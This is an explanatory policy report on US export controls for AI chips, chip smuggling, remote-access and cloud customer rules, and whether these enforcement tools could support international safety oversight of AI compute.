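# Export-control enforcement tools and safety oversight of AI compute

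## How AI chip export controls work and what safety oversight of compute would need

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of the most advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China and several other countries. This is an export control, a law that requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI models, and the controls are meant to keep that compute from rivals. The US government has also built or proposed supporting tools, including checks on cloud companies' customers, technical checks on where chips are, and reports on data centres and large training runs.

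Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are also interested in these tools, because they want governments to be able to oversee dangerous AI development by anyone, including American companies. Many of them think compute is the most practical thing to monitor. Whether tools designed to enforce export controls could also support this oversight depends on what they record, whom they cover and who has to cooperate for them to work.

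### How the licensing system works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It writes and enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter begins by classifying the item. Advanced AI chips fall under classification number 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. Performance thresholds determine which chips are covered (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A company can therefore design a slower chip that stays below the thresholds, as Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, did for the Chinese market with the H20.

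The exporter then asks where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any of the three can trigger a licence requirement. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in force since 19 November 2026, illustrates all three. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destinations that require a licence, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that someone will move the chips to a place or user the licence does not allow. An existing control on users covers any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China. It therefore treats the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm as Chinese. The rule also restricts use by requiring a licence when the exporter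 knows that the chips will go into a data centre that rents out a significant volume of compute to such companies.

Chips that require a licence can still be exported if BIS approves the application. BIS reviews applications under a stated policy, such as a presumption of denial or case-by-case review, and it can attach conditions. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change opened a route for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) lists the conditions applicants must accept. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American users, the chips must pass through a US testing laboratory, and the recipient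 must screen out unauthorised remote users. Because buyers must agree to such conditions to get the chips, BIS can use them to request information it could not otherwise get. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit compliance well once the chips are in China.

The rules also apply to goods already abroad. A re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer between two firms in the same country, may need a licence. The foreign direct product rule covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most American-designed AI chips are made outside the United States. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule also applies to a data centre that changes its customers after the original export, even if the present owner of the chips had no part in that sale.

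The controls reach further in law than in practice. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the companies that build servers around its chips are not liable for a later reseller's actions unless they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion. Under BIS guidance, sellers must inquire when a transaction shows suspicious signs, and they may not deliberately keep themselves ignorant. Foreign resellers are also liable, but BIS generally needs help from a foreign company's government to trace a chip through that company's records.

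The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since BIS imposed the first broad restrictions in October 2022. BIS tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. The Trump administration also required licences for the H20 in April 2025 but lifted that restriction in July, and China then began restricting H20 imports itself. The H200 decision followed in January 2026 and the rule on rented compute in November. That rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, so its terms may still change.

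### Why enforcement became the problem

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before reaching its final user. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro, and many buy from resellers supplied by distributors. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors but describe the resellers as a diffuse global network of smaller firms. Chips can be diverted at every sale, and much of the chain is in places where American investigators can't seize goods or question people.

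Gregory Allen told a House committee that there is no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023, and that his industry sources said big operations were running by early 2024. The largest case so far came to light in 2026, when prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that the men sent the servers to a front company, which passed them on towards China, and that the conspirators set up non-working replicas with realistic serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

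The total number of chips that get past export controls is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives a seemingly settled figure of over 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name its source. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, which gives a median estimate of 466,000 chips for those two years. Another possible source is the figure of 452,000 that Epoch attributes to ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published *How Much Compute Does China Have?* However, that figure is in H100-equivalents, a unit that converts a mix of chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, and ChinaTalk's count of physical chips is lower. An earlier model from the think tank Center for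 a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covers only 2024.

| Estimate | Period | Chips, median (90% range) | H100-equivalents, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

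All figures in the table are as Epoch reports them. Epoch's own estimate combines two approaches. The first counts chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legitimate supply chain, then adjusts down for allegations that may be false and up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each one handles. Both should give roughly the same total, since a smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and enter the grey market, and their ranges do overlap.

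I would not put much weight on the central number.

Epoch's model assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%, a guess based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The model scales up from allegations covering roughly 157,000 chips, and more than four-fifths of those chips come from two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. The agreement between the three estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model and Epoch took its 2024 vendor figures from CNAS too. Despite these weaknesses, smuggling on the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips is likely, and a total below 200,000 would be surprising.

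The agency responsible for stopping this flow, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is small. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $235 million, according to Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case alone. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, the division that reviews more than 30,000 licence applications a year had 218 employees, or nearly 140 applications per employee. Jeffrey Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas.

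The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. This would increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669, with 65 officials overseas. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, but it was still a committee draft on 12 November 2026. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full request would not close the gap, and they favour methods that give much of the work to exporters and private auditors. More staff would also not ensure that the department is willing to pursue its cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (3 December 2026) reported insiders' accounts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had obstructed investigations, and that frustrated investigators had turned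 to the FBI. Lutnick's office reportedly denies this.

### Why safety researchers look to compute

The case for overseeing AI through its hardware predates most of these enforcement problems. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the standard version in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial work, and enforce limits on dangerous work. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to govern because people can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and four of their properties make them easier to govern.

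Large collections of AI chips are detectable because a big training run needs a building full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller or government can withhold them, as export controls already do. Both the chips and the work they perform can be counted. The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each completes per second and the number of seconds they run. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, a chip completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A developer would need about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips for 29 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

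Finally, only a handful of companies design the chips, fewer still can manufacture them, and the most advanced factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that can influence those firms can in principle learn where every new chip goes first. Ansari warns that this advantage is temporary. Some of the hardware features that an international agreement would need are still years from working, and chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then.

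Chips are easy to count as they leave the factory but hard to track once they have passed through a few resellers. In the best available model of smuggling, the top of the estimated range is five times the bottom. Measuring how chips are used is harder still. Ansari found that compute rules in the EU and the United States, and the voluntary British approach, all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A safety regulator would need to know where the large clusters are, who controls them and what kind of work they are doing, and would need some power to intervene. A list of first buyers gives only part of the information needed on location and control.

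### Denial and assurance

Export controls aim to deny compute to particular parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says they are meant to restrict China's access to technologies that would modernise its military. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, more bluntly describes controls that "strangle China's compute pipeline". Officials have been less clear about how far denial should go. Tang and Tran could not tell from the H200 decision whether the goal was to cap Chinese capability, slow it, or shape the conditions under which it grows. Whichever goal was intended, the controls single out developers by nationality.

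Safety oversight is meant to provide assurance about what every capable developer does, so it requires different information from export control. Under the November rule, chips going to the five newly listed countries need no licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. This exemption makes sense if the aim is to prevent Chinese access. But an American company building a very large cluster in Malaysia is among the first things a safety regulator would need to know about, and so is a cluster in Texas, which involves no export.

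The two aims also differ in how much leakage is acceptable. A denial policy can succeed even if some chips get through, because each obstacle raises the price and delays the buyer. Tavenner's interview describes the goal of enforcement as disrupting large smuggling rings, since stopping every chip is impossible. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3% of the world's stock, which might be acceptable under a denial policy. It is also about as much as xAI, one of the leading American AI developers, had at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, but a regulator trying to vouch for every developer able to train a dangerous model would have to establish that they are, and could not do so from the export records.

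## The argument that export-control tools can later serve safety

Export records can't be used to check every AI developer today, but some researchers think enforcing export controls could lead to tools that can. Avellar and Grunewald, whose main concern is smuggling, expect that governments may eventually need international agreements on advanced AI, and that those agreements would need credible monitoring. They write that export enforcement "provides an opportunity to test the mechanisms that could support broader AI agreements". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies chip features that could prove or limit how owners use their chips. It suggests that checking claims about exported chips may be "one of the earliest governance applications" of such hardware, because many foreign buyers would like a way to prove that they are complying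 with their licence conditions.

The claim that tools for enforcing export controls can later serve safety oversight is the groundwork argument. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but it rests on five premises:

1. Safety oversight has to know who holds large amounts of compute, where it is and what they use it for, and has to be able to withhold it.
2. Export enforcement needs much of the same knowledge and power.
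3. Governments can redirect the enforcement tools to safety at an acceptable cost.
4. Without competition between countries, nobody would build the tools in time.
5. Building them for competition does not destroy the conditions for using them for safety.

### How far the two purposes overlap

Overseeing compute makes sense only if dangerous AI needs a lot of it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) concedes that the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers could get the same results with better algorithms or with chips spread across many sites.

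Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined where enforcement would fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. An international agreement has to keep monitored data centres within the rules, ensure all new chips go to monitored data centres, and find the chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. A cluster at that limit could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month, so there is already little margin. A dangerous model trained on a much smaller cluster would be strong evidence against the first premise.

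Export enforcement and safety oversight overlap more in tracking where chips are than in checking what they are used for. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, which would help export enforcement just as much. Seven also call for inspections inside data centres to check what the chips are doing, which export enforcers hardly attempt. Only three include export controls on AI chips.

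Export enforcement can contribute a good deal to safety oversight on where chips are and who owns them, but much less on how they are used. Of the ten checks that Avellar and Grunewald assess, six establish where chips are, two establish who the customer is and two concern use. The three checks they rate as highly effective all concern location. They rate one of the checks on use medium and the other low, though all the ratings are their own judgement, not test results. If the most dangerous projects turn out to run in well-known clusters owned by properly licensed companies, the overlap between export enforcement and safety oversight will be of little value, because nobody will need help finding the chips.

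### Three kinds of reuse

Reusing a tool for a new purpose can mean three things, and a tool may allow one kind of reuse but not another. Technical reuse requires a mechanism that works for the new purpose. Institutional reuse requires existing auditors, registries and trained staff that can take on the work. Legal reuse requires that a government have the legal authority to apply the tool to the new purpose.

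One of the checks on use that Avellar and Grunewald propose is a compute provisioning audit. A cloud company would use its allocation and billing records to estimate how many FLOP each customer had used, and would report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. Safety thresholds are already set in FLOP, so the audit could be reused for safety with almost no technical change.

Most of the necessary institutions do not exist. BIS has no scheme for accrediting auditors. Unless cloud companies shared information, a customer could stay below a reporting threshold by dividing its work among several of them.

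The lack of legal authority is a bigger obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald describe the audit as a condition that BIS could place on foreign cloud companies in return for American chips. That condition would not cover an American cloud company that rents chips in Virginia to an American developer, so a safety regulator would need some other authority to ask that company for the same spreadsheet.

Reusing an export-control mechanism for safety is harder when two governments have to trust the results. The study of hardware-enabled guarantees points out that a mechanism can enforce one country's export controls without being internationally trustworthy. BIS could rely on readings from servers that Nvidia runs, but China would have little reason to accept those readings as proof of what American companies were doing, and the United States would be just as wary of a Chinese system. A design that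 satisfies both sides has to let both inspect it, and adding that ability later may be expensive. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that when countries act alone, they end up with separate national regimes, and evasion tends to happen in the gaps between them. The third premise would be seriously weakened if engineers found that an export-control mechanism needed a new chip design before a foreign government could trust it.

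A recent case shows how broadly existing export-control law can be applied. On 12 June 2026 BIS ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless it obtained a licence. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let attackers use Fable 5 for cyberattacks. Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* that the order relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted partners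 to use Mythos 5, and by 1 July it had also reversed the Fable 5 ban.

The US government used an export law against an American developer because of a risk of misuse, and it did so within days. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of the chips that train it. In a sense, the government reused export law for safety.

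It is a poor fit for safety oversight, however. The order restricted foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, because the law can treat giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export". It gave BIS no authority over an American citizen who used the same jailbreak, and it came after the models were finished. Reddie also considers it unsettled whether the law covers access to a model that never leaves American servers. Institutional oversight was weaker still. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place or was required.

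### Whether competition is needed to build the tools

The fourth premise is about what would happen without competition, so it is hard to test. If it is false, governments may still be able to reuse the tools, but people who care only about safety would have less reason to support building them in their export-control form.

Some evidence weighs against this argument. The EU's AI Act set a compute threshold to manage risks from AI without a chip embargo. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) thought that verification through on-chip features might first arise within a single country, as a way for a government to check that its own companies were following its training rules. That would lead to the same hardware without export controls. But existing compute rules rely on companies' self-reporting, and no safety law has yet required a chipmaker to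 build anything.

The competitive motive has produced more pressure on hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion, and a House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

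Even so, the tools may arrive late. As of 18 November 2026, Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, and the March version gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). If the Act became law this month, the deadline would fall in December 2027. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

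A treaty negotiated from scratch would probably take longer. Bernabei and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded eleven years after the first American proposal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on states' ability to check each other's compliance. If so, having working tools before negotiations start could matter a great deal, even if they were built to enforce export controls.

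The same history could also make other countries less willing to accept these tools. Zilan Qian's essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"* argues that equating the two harms the cause of AI safety in China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies that the controls do reduce existential risk but concedes that they divide the world into winners and losers. The fifth premise would fail if China or other necessary partners rejected a tool because of its origins, even after the United States offered to apply it to itself.

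### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield gives the most developed account of how export controls could become safety oversight. Belfield treats the October 2022 controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips, and the Secure Chips Agreement as the bargain that would complete it.

Under this bargain, each participating government regulates its own leading developers, who have to give notice of very large training runs, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A company that refuses is not allowed to accumulate the chips it would need for such a run. A new International AI Agency turns these national rules into common safeguards and monitors whether countries keep to them. The participating countries agree not to export large quantities of the latest chips to any country that the agency has not found compliant. This copies the nuclear Non-Proliferation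 Treaty, which ties exports of nuclear material to inspections. A country that loses access can regain it by coming back into compliance.

Two features of the chip market make the threat effective. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps in production, so the agreement could work with few active members. And chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't escape the rules for long by stockpiling. Belfield also expects members to defend the system out of self-interest, since none would want to supply a "compute haven" whose lax rules undercut their own.

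Belfield describes four phases for building a safety system. First, participating countries would give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record its transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. Second, they would keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, and check it with random audits. Third, they would require security features on the chips themselves, such as a mechanism that slows or stops a chip unless it regularly receives a signed certificate. They would withhold chips from countries that stay outside the system only in the fourth phase.

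The first three phases would be worthwhile for export enforcement alone. Someone who cared only about keeping chips from China could support all three and still oppose the fourth. Belfield considers it an advantage that governments can strengthen the controls now and decide about the safety agreement later. This is also the weakest point of the groundwork argument, because governments may complete the third phase and never proceed to the safety agreement.

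Some of Belfield's assumptions are also out of date. Belfield wrote in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that the controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, so conditional access would be an improvement for Beijing. Since then, the United States has opened a route for H200 sales to China, and the best estimate of smuggling is in the hundreds of thousands of chips. The conditions on those sales don't require China to regulate its developers, so the United States is giving China part of the reward without getting any safeguards in return.

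China's place in the bargain is unclear. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, but a country outside the agency has no obvious way to earn its approval. The proposal would also disappoint chip importers that lack strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Members could also defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a similar system, in which members share a list of controlled countries and exports in effect need a licence from an international authority, and finds that it would be hard to protect against a member that later breaks it.

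### The global pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Compute Pause Button, a system that could temporarily stop anyone in the world from training AI models with more than a set amount of compute. It would combine three sets of measures. Changes to hardware would cap the number of operations a chip can perform or restrict how chips connect to each other. Tracing measures would track chips and customers through a global registry, chain-of-custody records and customer checks. Legal measures would include export controls and limits on how many chips factories may produce. They compare the three sets to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed.

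Each measure would also need a rule, a way of enforcing it and a way of checking afterwards that it worked. The model is taxation, in which a tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for cheating. The threshold would have to change over time, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly.

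Unlike Belfield's bargain, a pause would have no compliant buyers to reward. It would bind American developers in American data centres, where export controls don't apply, so it would have to rely mainly on production limits and hardware caps there. Customer checks and tracing could carry over from export enforcement. The proposal shows which parts a pause would need, but it does not explain how a government would move from controls on China to limits at home, and it explicitly does not assume that the political will exists.

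### The case against building on chip controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser give the bluntest rejection, calling the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They were criticising the use of export controls on AI models, but their reasons also apply to the groundwork argument. They argue that three years of tightening did not give the United States a lasting lead, and may have sped up the loss of the lead it had by pushing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. They point out that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, similarly argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort.

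Usage on one platform is weak evidence about who has the most capable models, since cheap models would attract traffic even if they were much less capable. The criticism mainly weakens the assumption that governments will still be able to withhold chips when safety requires it, and does not show that a registry or an audit would fail technically. After the United States approved the H200 sales, the Chinese government discouraged Chinese developers from buying the chips so that they would use domestic ones. Chips that China designs and makes for itself would not appear in an American registry, and the United States could not threaten to cut off their supply. If Chinese developers can train leading models on domestic chips, the bargain that Belfield describes will offer them little.

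Graylin and Rosenwasser would regulate models directly instead. China already requires a security assessment before public release, and more than 700 generative models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. Such reviews need no chip tracking, but they depend on developers submitting their models, so they do not help against secret training runs.

### Four questions for any tool

A safety regulator deciding whether to adopt one of these tools would need to ask who holds the compute, where it is, what the holder is using it for, and whether anyone can stop that use.

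To oversee AI compute for safety, a regulator has to identify the people renting chips as well as the legal owner, and trace any front companies to whoever controls them. It also needs to know where the chips are now, since they may have been resold several times after the first delivery. Their use is harder to establish, because the regulator cannot tell from the number of chips alone whether a cluster is training a new model or serving customers of an old one. To stop a dangerous project, the regulator needs a practical means, such as refusing further chips or cutting off rented access, and the legal authority to use it before the training run ends.

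Each question needs an answer for an American company in Texas as well as for a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. If the tool is to support an agreement between rivals, a government that did not build it must also be able to trust the answers.

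## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

A company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one. For example, a cloud provider in Malaysia can buy chips, install them in its own data centre and sell time on them over the internet, so a developer in Beijing can train a model on hardware that never enters China. Until November 2026, American export controls mostly did not cover this practice, known as remote access.

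The gap goes back to a 2009 legal opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a cloud is not subject to the export rules (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). An export sends someone a physical item, a piece of code or controlled technology, but someone who rents chips receives only the results of the computation. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm could therefore rent a server from a neighbouring company without a licence, but it still needed one to buy the same server, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May.

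### Egan and Heim's proposal

The first detailed plan for checking cloud customers was motivated by safety concerns. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published it in October 2023 as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to put a similar duty on companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

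Egan and Heim preferred controls on renting to controls on sales because a seller loses control of a chip once it ships. A cloud provider keeps the chip, knows how much compute each customer has, can limit the amount, and can suspend access at any time. A government could therefore allow small amounts and refuse large ones, which an embargo on chips cannot do. Egan and Heim also expected the records to give officials warning of sudden advances in AI capabilities and to give the government practice in regulating AI. Closing the loophole in export controls was a further benefit. Their case is close to the reverse of the groundwork argument, because a tool built for safety would also have served export enforcement.

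Under the scheme, the government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and revise it as the technology changed. It would also tell providers what records to keep and which customers to report, hire people able to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt something similar.

The international part matters most, because customers can avoid the checks by renting from a provider in a country without them. Developers that own their data centres also avoid the checks, since they have no provider to report on them. But the scheme was triggered by the amount of compute rather than the customer's nationality, and none of the government's later instruments kept that feature.

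### The 2024 cloud rule

The Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks on 29 January 2024. The legal basis was a cybersecurity executive order that President Trump had signed in January 2021, the day before he left office, which told Commerce to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers under false names, using them to attack American targets and disappearing before investigators arrived. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI added a duty to report when foreigners trained large models, and Commerce put both requirements into one proposal.

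Under the proposal, an American cloud company would have to find out whether each customer was foreign. It would have to record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses the customer connected from. It would also have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least a quarter of the business or had substantial control over it. The company would have to verify this information and certify to the Commerce Department each year that its checks were working. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

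The AI provision covered fewer customers but required more information. A provider would have 15 days to file a report after learning of a transaction that could let a foreign person train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would give the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and end dates, and the steps taken to protect the finished model from theft. Commerce deferred setting the exact technical threshold. Biden's order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations on a large, tightly connected cluster, ten times the EU's figure. Ten thousand H100s would need about 290 days to perform that many operations.

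These reports would be more useful to a safety regulator than anything else in this family of rules, because they describe a particular training run and may arrive before it finishes. The reporting duty did not single out adversary countries, so a French company would have triggered a report as easily as a Chinese one. An American company never would have, because the duty was based on emergency powers against foreign cyber threats.

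The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still require the identity checks.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to close the gap by changing the export control statute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after the Senate did not pass an earlier version. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that BIS could extend existing controls to remote access where use of an item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

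The bill would give BIS the authority to regulate remote access by foreign persons, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. It would not itself ban any rentals, and BIS would still have to write the rules. The vote came the same month BIS opened a route for H200 sales to China, and Tang and Tran thought the two moves together sent mixed signals.

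Two Republicans and two Democrats sponsor or cosponsor the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate has moved slowly, and *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed the bill as pending on 4 December.

The bill's "serious risk" test covers more than foreign adversaries, although the House committee on China praised the bill as a way to keep them away from AI chips. The test concerns how someone might use an item, so a dangerous training run by a company from a friendly country could meet it. A future BIS could write a safety rule for foreign cloud customers on that basis, but not for Americans.

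### The November 2026 rule

The administration acted before the Senate did. The interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 controls the movement of chips to data centres that provide remote access, not remote access itself. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the text, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, had never seen happen before.

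Chips going to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies from China and the other D:5 countries require a licence. The requirement also covers indirect access, such as when a provider rents to a Singaporean broker that it knows will rent to a Chinese company. Under export law, a provider "knows" this if it is aware of a high probability that the broker will do so.

Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can complete each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips of early 2025, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. The limit is therefore about 760 H100-class chips, or fewer if the chips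 are newer.

That is a small cluster by current standards. At the training rate used earlier for an H100, 760 chips would take just over a year to complete 10^25 FLOP. A Chinese company that stayed under the limit at one data centre would therefore struggle to train a model large enough for the EU to presume systemic risk, though this may not be why BIS chose the number. But the limit applies to computing capacity, not total computation, so a company could stay under it by running 700 chips for two years and still do far more computation than one that exceeded it by renting 2,000 chips for a week.

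The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" data centres that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether BIS would count them together, and whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of five unconnected providers. If it joined the chips over the internet for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know.

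#### Who needs a licence, and who has to check

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. Most of what these companies learn will probably stay in their own files. BIS sees it when a company applies for a licence or when investigators ask for records.

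A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers later, even though nothing has moved. Export law defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so a new tenant can count as a transfer. BIS also dropped the usual allowance for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

Data centres that already provided significant compute to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If they comply, BIS will have a nearly complete list of overseas data centres with large Chinese tenants. Some providers will presumably drop these customers instead, or reduce the compute they supply to stay under the limit. Morrison Foerster also notes that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of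 earlier deployments, which is unsurprising given BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

BIS will review licence applications case by case. An approval could be more useful to a safety regulator than a refusal, because BIS could require the provider to report on how the tenant uses the computing power. A refused tenant goes elsewhere, perhaps to smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China.

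The only exemption based on use is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media companies show their users. They need no licence because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. But a social media company may also train language models, and it can use the same chips for both. The provider therefore has to decide whether to believe what the customer says about its use of the chips, which is a hard problem in compute oversight.

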